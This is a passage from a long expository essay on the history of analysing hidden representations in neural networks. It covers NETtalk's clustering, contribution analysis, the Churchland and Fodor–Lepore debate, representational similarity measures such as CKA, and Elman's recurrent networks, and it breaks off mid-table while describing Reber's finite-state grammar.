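Each output unit responds to a weighted sum of the hidden activities, whereas the clustering uses distances between activation vectors. A hidden unit with a large activity but tiny outgoing weights counts fully in the distance and hardly affects the output, so a clear branch in the tree may reflect a difference that has little effect on the output.

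The main split in NETtalk's hidden activity, between vowels and consonants, is more likely than most to have affected the output, because the two classes need different output codes. Early in training, the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling, and a well-trained network rarely confused the two classes. Rosenberg also found that the network's wrong vowels tended to resemble the right ones in tongue position and height. This is indirect evidence that the finer structure in his tree affected the output, though similar spellings could cause the same mistakes.

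Dennis Sanger proposed a more direct method in 1989, called contribution analysis. As Shultz and Elman describe it in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, the contribution of a hidden unit to an output unit, for a given input, is

c = w · a · (2t − 1)

where a is the hidden unit's activity, w is the weight from it to the output unit, and t is the correct output, 0 or 1. The last factor is 1 or −1, so a positive contribution always pushes the output towards the right answer. Suppose an output unit should be off, and two hidden units both have activity 0.9. One has a weight of −3 to the output and contributes 2.7. The other has a weight of 0.1 and contributes −0.09. In a clustering of activities, the two units would count equally.

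Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. The contributions formed a three-dimensional array indexed by output unit, hidden unit and input. He took slices of the array, each for a single output or hidden unit, and analysed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A slice for one output unit shows which hidden units work together to drive it, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which output units it affects.

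A problem with the method is that its formula includes the correct answer t, which the network does not have when it computes its own answer. When Thomas Shultz and Jeffrey Elman analysed networks that tell two interlocking spirals apart, they found that multiplying by the sign of the target partly hid how the networks separated the spirals. They suggested that leaving the sign out might sometimes be better, although the analysis would then no longer show which contributions help.

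Bullinaria used the output weights but not the targets. For each phoneme, he placed every word according to the total input it gave that phoneme's output unit. "Give" and "pint" now fell on the correct sides, with "pint" close to the border between long and short "i". He also tried discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the direction that best separates two given groups. With 160 words and 300 hidden units, it separated long from short "i" perfectly, but it did just as well when he assigned the words to the two groups at random. With so many dimensions and so few words, some direction will separate almost any grouping, so finding one is no evidence that the network represents the distinction.

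### Three networks, one tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting weights and repeated the clustering on each. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. But the trees had the same hierarchy, though some details differed. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the properties networks have in common lie "at the level of functional groupings of cells", and suggested that the same might be true of the brain. If so, a detailed map of the connections between neurons might reveal little about what a brain area does.

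The trees are similar, but the networks need not have learned the same thing to produce them. All three received the same letters and output codes, and by the calculation above, even untrained networks with different random weights should keep roughly the same inputs close together. Learning accounts only for the agreement beyond that baseline. Shultz and Elman also found the same main distinctions in each set of three networks they trained on the same problem, though the largest distinction was usually the one the training had explicitly required.

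Stephen Hanson, who had helped with the statistics for NETtalk, took up the wider question with David Burr in *What Connectionist Models Learn* (Hanson and Burr, 1990). They argued that connectionist models are distinctively valuable because researchers can use them to study how learning and representation affect each other. In a published reply, *Problems of Extension, Representation and Computational Irreducibility*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1990) praised their detailed observations but found their concept of representation vague. He wanted a formal theory that specified which structures had to match. The claim about NETtalk's three networks has the same gap, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no rule for how far two trees may differ and still count as the same.

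Sparse autoencoders show a version of the problem within a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% were shared. They recommend treating such a set of features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. NETtalk's trees agreed much more closely, but a tree of 79 averages is a far coarser description, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the trees by eye. Numerical measures for comparing two networks came later.

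## Comparing the representations of differently trained networks

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had compared networks' representations by eye. A numerical method for doing this came out of a dispute in philosophy over whether two people, or two networks, can ever have the same concept.

### State-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in the late 1980s that a concept is a position or region in activation space, and that concepts with similar meanings lie close together. One of his examples was a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell had helped develop. Townsend (2023) describes it in detail in *Representation in Neural Networks*. The network receives a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, and its output units give a code for the person, the person's sex, and whether the picture shows a face. After training on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without faces, it identified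 98% of new photographs of the same people and got the sex of strangers right about 80% of the time.

Training had divided the hidden layer's activation space into one region for faces and another for everything else. The face region contained a male part and a female part, each with smaller regions for individual people. Churchland treated the average of the vectors in a region as its prototype, or most typical point. Points halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to faces of ambiguous sex. The units were less informative, because each responded to broad patterns across the whole face rather than to a particular feature.

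In his early writing, Churchland treated each axis of an activation space as a property. A colour, for example, is a point in a space whose three axes measure the response to three ranges of wavelength. On this view, two people have the same concept of orange if orange occupies the same position in both their spaces.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this idea in their 1992 book *Holism*. They asked what makes two people's spaces the same. The axes would have to stand for the same properties in both, so Churchland needs to explain what makes two properties the same before he can explain what makes two concepts the same. They considered this the old problem about sameness of meaning in a new form.

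As with NETtalk, networks that start from different weights need not develop matching hidden units. If one network has five hidden units and the other ten, the units cannot be paired one to one. The two networks' inputs may also encode the same objects differently. Fodor and Lepore concluded that, on Churchland's theory, the meaning of each thought depends on all the thinker's other thoughts, and there is no way to tell whether two thinkers' systems of thoughts are alike. They argued that this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

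Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, illustrate the problem with two people's concepts of Nebraska. One believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and Churchland's theory doesn't define a distance between concepts in spaces with different axes. They also ask what gives an axis its meaning. If an axis means redness because of its position in some further space, the same question arises about that space. If it means redness because red things cause activity along it, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning directly from dogs, without needing a position in a space.

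Churchland changed his account in 1998. A point in activation space now got its content from its position relative to the other meaningful points, together with its causal relations to stable features of the world. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. In each network, lines between the four prototypes form a solid with four corners. If the two solids have the same shape, the networks represent the families in the same way, even if one solid lies elsewhere in its space or faces another direction. He proposed a formula for comparing the solids:

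similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Here AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network, A′B′ is the distance between the same two in the other, and the average is over all pairs of prototypes. However, Churchland relied on a different measure for evidence that real networks agree.

### Correlating distances

Cottrell and the philosopher Aarre Laakso developed a measure for comparing representations across networks. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they accept that the meaning of a point in activation space depends on its relations to other points, but argue that it is possible to compare such relations across spaces. Later researchers usually cite the longer version, published in 2000.

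The procedure starts by giving the same m stimuli to both networks. Stimulus i produces the activation vector xᵢ in one network and yᵢ in the other, and the two vectors may have different lengths. The researcher computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of vectors within each network:

dᵢⱼ = √Σₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²  and  eᵢⱼ = √Σₖ(yᵢₖ − yⱼₖ)²

This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, in the same order. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the lists, where d̄ and ē are the average distances:

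r = Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)(eᵢⱼ − ē) / √(Σ(dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ(eᵢⱼ − ē)²)

Suppose network A has two hidden units and network B has three, and both receive a red, a yellow and a blue sample. The activations are invented.

| Sample | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Yellow | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) |
| Blue | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) |

Nobody could match the units of A with the units of B, but the distances pair up without difficulty:

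| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yellow–blue | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Red–blue | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The average distances are 0.4 and 0.533. The numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is √(0.02 × 0.0867) = 0.0416, so r = 0.96. If red and blue swap vectors in network B, its distances become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, and r falls to 0.24. The three points in B still form the same triangle, but r changes because the measure depends on which sample produced each point.

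The correlation stays the same if one network's points all shift, rotate or flip together, or are all scaled by the same factor. A rotation mixes the units' activities, so it can change what every unit responds to. Laakso and Cottrell therefore do not need to answer Fodor and Lepore's question about matching the axes, but their measure also does not show what a particular unit does.

Churchland's formula gives 0.88 for networks A and B. If one network's distances are exactly double the other's, the formula gives 0.67, while the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Townsend compared the two measures on his own networks and on simple shapes and found that they could disagree. He preferred the correlation because it was more sensitive to relevant differences in structure.

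### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on networks that sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Their data described the light from 627 samples at 61 wavelengths, and for the first experiment they kept 12 of the 61 numbers. They presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" code gives each of the 12 numbers to one input unit.
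- The binary code writes each number with eight on-off units.
- The Gaussian code spreads each number over five units, with a peak near the right value.
- The sequential code uses only the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one input unit for each digit.

The sequential code contains no measurement of light. It still carries some information about colour, because the list began with 115 reds, followed by 120 yellows, and so on.

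For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units. The 627 samples give 196,251 pairwise distances per network. The distances always had correlations above 0.87 between networks trained on the same code from different starting weights. The correlations were above 0.8 between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between those networks and the ones trained on the sequential code.

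The agreement between the real, binary and Gaussian networks is less surprising than it seems, because their input codes were already correlated. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the codes to arrange the samples differently, but the real and Gaussian codes had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary code had one of about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, so it provides the proper test of different "species".

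In a second experiment, they used all 61 wavelengths and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another, both for the real code and for a version of the sequential code. Their hidden layers had an average correlation with the input of only 0.232 for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential one, so they were not copying the input. Ten networks with five hidden units each, trained from different starting weights, were also highly correlated with one another, at 0.929 for the real code and 0.944 for the sequential one.

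However, the correlation between networks trained on the two different input codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. In the second experiment they stopped training a network once its error on held-out samples had not fallen for 50 sweeps, while in the first they had often trained for much longer. They did not test this explanation by training the second set for longer. Their results are therefore good evidence that network size and starting weights make little difference on this task, but much weaker evidence that the input code makes little difference.

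### How much agreement the task guarantees

The task itself can produce a high correlation between the distances in two networks. Any network that separates the five colours well will place samples of the same colour closer together than samples of different colours. The same distances will therefore be small in any two such networks, even if the networks differ completely in which colours they place near each other.

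A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that all samples of the same colour produce the same vector, so their distances are 0. Let p be the fraction of pairs with the same colour. The remaining distances vary around their average, with a standard deviation s times as large as the average, and the variations in the two networks are unrelated. The expected correlation is then roughly

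r = p / (p + s²)

With five colours of similar frequency, p is about 0.2. Three hidden units that are each fully on or off can form eight vectors, the corners of a cube. If each network puts its five colours on different corners at random, s is about 0.2, which gives r ≈ 0.83. This is close to the lowest correlations that Laakso and Cottrell found between the real, binary and Gaussian networks. Real hidden layers need not fit this simple model, and the tree diagrams of their networks grouped colours in ways that seemed natural to people. But Laakso and Cottrell did not report the correlation between the averages for the five colours, which would have tested whether the networks agreed about the relations between colours.

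Townsend later made this comparison with networks that recognise faces. He trained five networks of each hidden-layer size from 5 to 25 units on each of two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and the other of 15. Across all the photographs, the average correlation between networks was 0.83 for the first set and 0.74 for the second. For the average vectors of the different people, it was 0.07 in both sets. The networks with small hidden layers had all learned to separate the same people, but had arranged them differently.

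He also trained face networks with 80 hidden units, and these agreed on the arrangement too, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82 between the average vectors. His colour networks developed consistent structures as well, which matched people's judgements of which colours are alike. The difference may arise because the order of colours can be partly recovered from the light itself, whereas the task of naming people provides little basis for placing any two of them closer together. But the 80-unit face networks suggest that the size of the hidden layer also matters.

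The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Townsend's small face networks had similar outputs but largely different arrangements of their hidden layers, although the correlation over all photographs was high.

A comparison with networks that have not learned the categories would help to separate these effects. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* measured the hidden-layer distances between all pairs of eight lines, using six input codes. Networks were first trained only to reproduce their input, as a baseline for measuring how learning categories changed the distances.

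### Similar structure and the same content

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to the challenge, but Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different question. The axes of a hidden layer's activation space are units, and a point gives each unit's level of activity. The axes of what they call a semantic space are properties, such as being red or being far from Guadalajara. They say a method for comparing the states of brains with different numbers of neurons is useful, but they compare it to explaining how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, and say it does not show that similar brain states have similar meanings.

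They support this with a case about rocks. One person's space has only the axes hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. Another person's space also has an axis for being alive, and this person believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock could agree on the three shared axes and still be very different. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that a small space can match part of a larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, because they compute distances in the whole space. The extra axis would change the distances between rocks, turtles and other objects, and so lower the correlation, unless the stimuli did not vary along that axis, for example if they were all rocks of different weights and colours. A high correlation therefore applies only to the stimuli the researcher chose.

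A harder problem is that activation vectors for different things can have the same distances between them. Three musical notes could produce vectors exactly as far apart as those for red, yellow and blue in network A, but nobody would conclude that the network for notes represents colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this mistake by giving both networks the same samples, so the sample that causes a vector determines what the vector is about. This fits the second part of Churchland's 1998 account, which includes causal relations to the world. It also raises again Fodor and Lepore's question of why causes alone are not enough.

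A defender could answer that distances explain how a network uses its representations. If orange lies near red, the network is likely to treat a new orange sample as red, and its mistakes will follow the same pattern. Relative position therefore helps predict behaviour, but this is a more modest claim than a theory of what meanings are.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings can replace identical ones. A zircon resembles a diamond, but a person who wants a diamond may have no interest in a zircon, so an explanation of the person's choice has to distinguish them. Similarity also does not carry over from words to sentences. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", since both are felines. "Leopard" is similar to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since both are dangerous. Yet nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar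 in meaning to "cat". This objection is related to Fodor's better-known argument that networks cannot explain why people who understand one sentence also understand its rearrangements.

The zircon example also applies to networks unrelated to language. Two activation vectors can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of the border between two answers, as Bullinaria found with the vowels of "pint" and "tint". The answer depends on this difference, but it would hardly affect a correlation over thousands of distances.

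### Brains and large models

Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a model with a brain. They record from single cells or from voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures, and neither obviously corresponds to particular units in the model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, propose a solution very close to Laakso and Cottrell's. A researcher first compares the response patterns for each pair of stimuli and enters their dissimilarity in a table. Tables from a brain region and a model have the same rows and columns, so the researcher can compare them directly. Neuroscientists who describe the method trace its roots to studies of similarity in mathematical psychology around 1970, and mention Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 article among the related approaches.

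The method became popular in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence, but it has produced contradictory results about whether deep networks see as primates do. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that such contradictions can arise when researchers wrongly infer from the scores how a system works. For example, if all the animals in a set of pictures are brown and all the tools are grey, a network that uses shape and one that uses colour could have nearly the same table of dissimilarities. Adding grey animals to the set would distinguish the two networks.

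In 2019 Simon Kornblith, Hinton and two colleagues popularised a measure for deep networks called centred kernel alignment, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They cite Laakso and Cottrell's 2000 article among the studies they build on. The simplest version uses dot products instead of distances. After subtracting the average vector from each network's activations, the researcher computes the dot product Kᵢⱼ for every pair of stimuli in one network and Lᵢⱼ for the same pair in the other:

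CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums here include each stimulus paired with itself. The score lies between 0 and 1, and is 0.98 for the invented networks A and B. When red and blue exchange vectors in B, it falls only to 0.81, whereas Laakso and Cottrell's correlation fell to 0.24. Both numbers are unreliable with so few stimuli, but the example shows that a score of 0.8 can mean very different things on different measures. As with the colour networks, a score needs to be compared with what unrelated networks would get.

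*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, extends the question to networks that receive entirely different kinds of data. They argue that as models improve and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared model of the world. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned pictures. For each one, they found the pictures closest to it in the vision model and the captions closest to its caption in the language model, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models, which supports their argument, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or large remaining differences.

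## Elman's word-prediction networks: clusters and trajectories

The networks described so far treat each input separately. NETtalk received seven letters at a time, and nothing it computed for one window carried over to the next. Jeffrey Elman, of the University of California, San Diego, wanted a network that could process a sentence word by word. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) argues that a window limits the length of a pattern in advance and hides the similarity between patterns that start at different moments. The sequences 011100000 and 000111000 contain the same run of three 1s, but their input vectors differ in four of nine positions.

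### The copying step

Elman's alternative, the simple recurrent network (SRN), adapts a design by Michael Jordan in which a network received its own previous output as extra input. In an SRN, the extra input is the previous hidden layer. The network has one context unit for every hidden unit. After each word the computer copies the hidden activities into the context units, and at the next word these feed the hidden layer together with the new input:

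cₖ(t) = hₖ(t − 1)

hᵢ(t) = f(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ(t) + Σₖ uᵢₖcₖ(t))

Here a, c and h are the activities of the input, context and hidden units at step t, w and u are the weights into the hidden layer, b is a bias and f is the logistic function. The copying connections have a fixed weight of 1, and backpropagation adjusts all the other weights. Since h(t − 1) depends on h(t − 2), the hidden layer can carry traces of much earlier words. Harris and Elman describe it as a condensed record of past items that holds what is relevant to prediction.

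The memory is limited, partly because of how the network learns. Training treats the context units as ordinary inputs and does not trace errors back through earlier steps, so it does not correct weights for failing to store information that matters several words later. *Finding Liguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chater and Conkey, 1992) compared this procedure with one that does trace errors back through time, and found that Elman's version had only a limited ability to use past input.

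### Why prediction requires structure

Elman trained his networks to predict the next item in a sequence. The task needs no separate teacher, because the next item is the correct answer. It is also impossible to do perfectly, since many words can follow "the boy sees". Suppose that a particular word comes next with probability p, and that its output unit has activity y. The expected squared error is

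p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y²

An output unit's expected squared error changes with its activity y at a rate of 2(y − p), where p is the probability that the unit's word comes next. The error is therefore lowest when y = p. In a language where people eat only food, the network should respond to "woman eat" by activating the units for food words and leaving the others off.

The output units receive activity only from the hidden layer, so any two contexts that call for different predictions must produce different hidden vectors. Contexts that call for the same predictions tend to produce similar hidden vectors, but they do not have to. If "man" and "woman" are followed by the same words, for example, they produce similar errors, and the resulting corrections to their weights tend to bring their hidden vectors together.

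Two small experiments showed how prediction can reveal the structure of a sequence. In the first, Elman gave a network a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it. After 600 passes, the average error dropped at every third bit, the only bits that were predictable. One of the two hidden units came on for runs of identical bits and the other for alternating bits, rather than computing OR and AND as in the usual solution. In the second experiment, a network received 200 sentences as an unbroken stream of 4,963 letters. Its error was high on the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so the peaks roughly marked the word boundaries, which the input left out.

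### Twenty-nine words

For his best-known experiment, Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 nouns and verbs. The program sorted the words into classes, including human nouns, food nouns and verbs of destruction, and filled in templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun". Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,500 words with no breaks between them. Each word had its own input unit, out of 31, so the codes for "cat" and "dog" were as different as those for "cat" and "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and 150 context units, and Elman trained it on the full stream six times.

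To score the predictions, Elman calculated from the sentences how often each word followed each possible beginning. He compared these probabilities with the network's outputs, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors averaged 0.916, where 1 means that they have the same proportions. He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more, and saved the hidden vector for every word. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages into a tree, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done with NETtalk's letter-to-sound correspondences. The tree had these main branches:

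| Branch | Groups within it |
|---|---|
| Verbs | Object required; object optional; no object |
| Animate nouns | Humans; large animals; small animals |
| Inanimate nouns | Breakable things; food; other objects |

The input codes contained no information about these groups, so the groups must come from the order of the words. McClelland jokingly compared the network's task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio. The groups match the classes that Elman built into his generator, which makes the experiment a fair test of whether clustering can recover a known answer. Elman chose the labels, however, and they suggest more than the network had information about. The "large animals" include a dragon and a monster, but the network had no data on size, only sentences in which such creatures eat people and smash plates.

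Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", throughout a new set of 10,000 sentences. He gave "zog" its own input code, which the network had never received, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had held. Its position must come largely from the words before it, because the network had no training on its code. The hidden vector at a given word therefore represents the word together with what the sentence so far has made likely.

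This dependence on context led Tony Plate to warn Elman that his averages might form groups without any learning. Verbs follow nouns, and the context units pass on the vector of the previous word, so the averages for any two verbs would be similar even in a network with random weights. Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and the branches joined as they had in the tree of averages. The averages were therefore fair summaries, but the groups could still have formed without learning, because Elman did not report a tree for an untrained network, which would also receive its verbs after nouns.

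Others asked how much of the tree the network contributed. Chater and Conkey clustered hidden vectors in many ways, got similar results each time, and concluded that the categories seemed to be implicit in the statistics of the sequences. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered Elman's analyses in light of related work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater. If the word order already contains the categories, finding them in the hidden layer does not show that the network has any special ability to discover grammar. It can still show what the hidden layer represents, and the finer clustering was more informative about that.

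### A different vector for every use

The tree of individual vectors was too large to print, so Elman showed parts of the branches for "boy" and "girl". No two occurrences of "boy" had the same vector. Occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end. Those at the end were further arranged by the words that preceded them. The branch for "girl" was organised in the same way.

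In a conventional language program, the symbol for "boy" is the same everywhere, so the program needs additional labels to distinguish one boy from another or a subject from an object. The network's vector for "boy" already varies with the word's grammatical role. Elman compared a word to a number dialled into a combination lock, where each number changes the lock's state and its effect depends on the numbers before it.

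Elman, in *Language as a dynamical system*, goes further and claims that subject and object uses of a noun differ along the same dimension for all nouns. If so, moving from "boy" as object to "boy" as subject would take the vector in the same direction as moving from "girl" as object to "girl" as subject. However, Elman explains in a footnote to the same chapter that a tree cannot establish this. The footnote's example concerns the size of humans and animals, and some invented vectors make the point concrete:

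| | Small human | Large human | Small animal | Large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Network B | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, −1) |

Single-linkage clustering gives the same tree for both networks, in which two pairs each merge at a distance of 1 and then join at 4. In network A, adding (0, 1) to the vector for a small human or a small animal gives the vector for its large counterpart, so the network has a direction for size. In network B, the same step turns a small human into a large one but moves the small animal away from the large one. The trees don't show this difference in direction because clustering uses only distances.

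Clustering also shows only which states are similar, not the order in which they occur. Elman thought that much of what a network learned about grammar lay in how each word moves it from state to state, so in his next study he plotted the states in order.

### Sentences with relative clauses

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), Elman used about two dozen words and a small grammar with three complications. Verbs agreed in number with their subjects. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" could take one or not, and "walk" and "live" never took one. Any noun could have a relative clause beginning with "who", and that clause could contain further relative clauses.

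These rules interact. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to agree with "boys", even though "Mary" and the singular verb "chases" come between them. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but "boys" is already its object, so the next word should be a verb.

The network in Elman's diagram has layers of 26, 10, 70, 10 and 26 units. The two layers of 10 squeeze the word codes into a more compact form on the way in and out, and the 70 units in the middle are the ones that the computer copies to 70 context units. In pilot runs, the network failed to learn when it received the full mixture of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 new sentences:

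| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.0 |

Elman believed that learning simple sentences first gave the network a good basis for learning harder ones. On new sentences like those in the last phase of training, the average cosine between the network's outputs and the true probabilities of the next word was 0.852. After "boys who Mary", the network predicted a verb that requires an object. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys".

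### Sentences as paths

A sentence passes through a series of points in the 70-dimensional space of the middle layer, one for each word. Nobody can look at 70 dimensions, and Elman did not expect single units to be meaningful, so he used PCA to choose new axes. He ran the training sentences through the frozen network and saved the hidden vectors. PCA finds the direction v₁ along which these vectors vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on up to v₇₀. The position of a word's vector along component m is

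pₘ(t) = vₘ · (h(t) − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden vector. Plotting one or two of these numbers word by word turns a sentence into a path.

Component 2 encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" were apart after the first word and came together after the verb, when the subject's number no longer matters. The relative clauses in "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" are identical, but the two paths stayed apart throughout them and converged only at the main verb. Neither of these longer sentences was in the training data.

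In a plot of components 1 and 3, different kinds of verb ("walks", "sees" and "chases") occupied systematically different positions after the same subject, and object nouns lay below subject nouns. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs in general.

Elman used components 1 and 11 to examine embedding. "Boy chases boy" traced a simple path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced nearly the same shape, shifted left and slightly down, and lay nearer to whichever noun it described. A clause inside that clause produced another shifted copy. The representation deteriorated after about three levels. This did the most harm to sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", where the network must retain the number of each subject while it processes the embedded clauses. People also find such sentences hard, and Elman considered this gradual loss a strength of the network.

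### Small grammars and chosen components

The most obvious objection to these results is that the language was tiny. Elman admitted that the grammar had "barely scratched the surface" of natural language and that the network had no access to meaning. Robert Hadley and Gary Marcus argued in the 1990s that such networks could not generalise properly. For example, they could not use a noun as an object after being trained on it only as a subject. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, Elman replied by training a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network rarely predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to", though it predicted other human nouns. By 10,000 steps it predicted "boy" as well, but this prediction faded as training continued without "boy" ever appearing in that position.

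This reply weakens the claim that SRNs cannot generalise in this way, but it also shows that the result depends on when training stops. Elman thought this dependence reasonable, because a gap in a small sample may be an accident but probably reflects a rule if it persists. The experiment provides little evidence about larger grammars.

A second problem is how the analyst picks the components. With 70 components there are 2,415 pairs to plot, and Elman chose a few after looking at the paths. Each published plot shows at most four sentences, and with so many pairs, one may show a neat pattern in so few sentences by chance. Elman responded that the embedding pattern appeared in all sentences of the same grammatical form, but he gave no figures. A stricter test would have chosen the component using one set of sentences and measured how well it separated singular from plural subjects in another.

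PCA also ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, but a small variation can have a large effect. Suppose plural and singular subjects are equally common and lie 0.2 apart along some direction. The difference adds only 0.01 to the variance. But if a unit in the next layer has a weight of 20 along that direction, its total input changes by 4, enough to take its activity from 0.12 to 0.88. Component 11 could therefore matter a great deal despite its rank, and so could a lower-ranked component that Elman never plotted. Elman acknowledged another limitation, that PCA forces its axes to be at right angles when the network's own dimensions of variation may not be.

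### Readable and used

Good predictions show that the network uses some information about number. After it has processed "boys who Mary chases", only the hidden layer could still hold the fact that the subject was plural, since neither the current word nor the weights contain it. But this argument does not single out component 2, because the same information might also be spread over other components, and the output might depend on those.

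Elman's plots include an example of the network keeping information it did not need. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the depth of the last clause does not affect what comes next, yet the two relative clauses followed separate paths. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found something similar with strings from a simple formal grammar, where the hidden vectors encoded the whole route taken through the grammar.

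The experiment with "boy" is better evidence that positions in the space affect behaviour. The hidden vectors for "boy" lay close to those for other human nouns, and the network treated "boy" as it treated them, although no training sentence had used "boy" that way. But the vectors and the predictions changed together during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position. Elman did not run a direct test, which would have been easy in an SRN. He could have stopped the network after "boy who boys chase", shifted the hidden vector along component 2 to the plural position, and checked whether the network then predicted "chase" instead of "chases".

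### Components, probes and feature directions

Large language models also compute a different vector for each occurrence of a word, and researchers who study them often look for directions with a meaning. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors. To test for plural subjects, the probe learns a vector w and a constant b such that

w · h + b > 0

when the subject is plural, and not otherwise. Elman let the variance choose the directions and then looked for a grammatical property that matched one. With a probe, the researcher names the property first and can measure the accuracy on new sentences, which removes most of the freedom Elman had in choosing components. New sentences are essential, as Bullinaria's random groupings of NETtalk's words showed.

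Like Elman's plots, a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers can go further by adding a multiple of the direction the probe found to the model's activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Such a change shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but it may have little to do with how the model normally works, particularly if the added vector is larger than any that occurs when the model processes ordinary text.

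Sparse autoencoders drop the requirement that Elman disliked, because their directions need not be at right angles and can far outnumber the units. They also bring back the problem of choice on a larger scale, since the analyst has thousands of directions to label. Work from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on how special those directions are. Korznikov and colleagues found that nearly random directions worked about as well, and Paulo and Belrose found that a different random start gave mostly different features. PCA is more dependable in the narrow sense that the same vectors always give the same components, apart from their signs. Elman did not report whether a second copy of his network, started from different weights, would also have represented grammatical number on its second component.

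## Networks that learned grammars: state machines or continuous dynamics

Elman could plot the path that a sentence took through his network's hidden layer, but he had no exact list of states to compare it with. Other researchers trained recurrent networks on strings from a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them as symbols arrive. Because they knew the machine, they could check whether the hidden layer had come to work like it. If it had, a short table of states could describe the network in place of its weights. But hidden units take continuous values, and researchers disagreed about whether such a table describes the network or only the analyst's division of its activation space.

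### A grammar with six states

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, used a grammar that Arthur Reber had devised in the 1960s for experiments on how people learn rules without instruction. A string starts in state 0 and ends when it reaches state 5:

| State | Possible letters and next states |
|---|---|
| 0 | T → 1, P → 2 |
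| 1 | S → 1, X → 3 |
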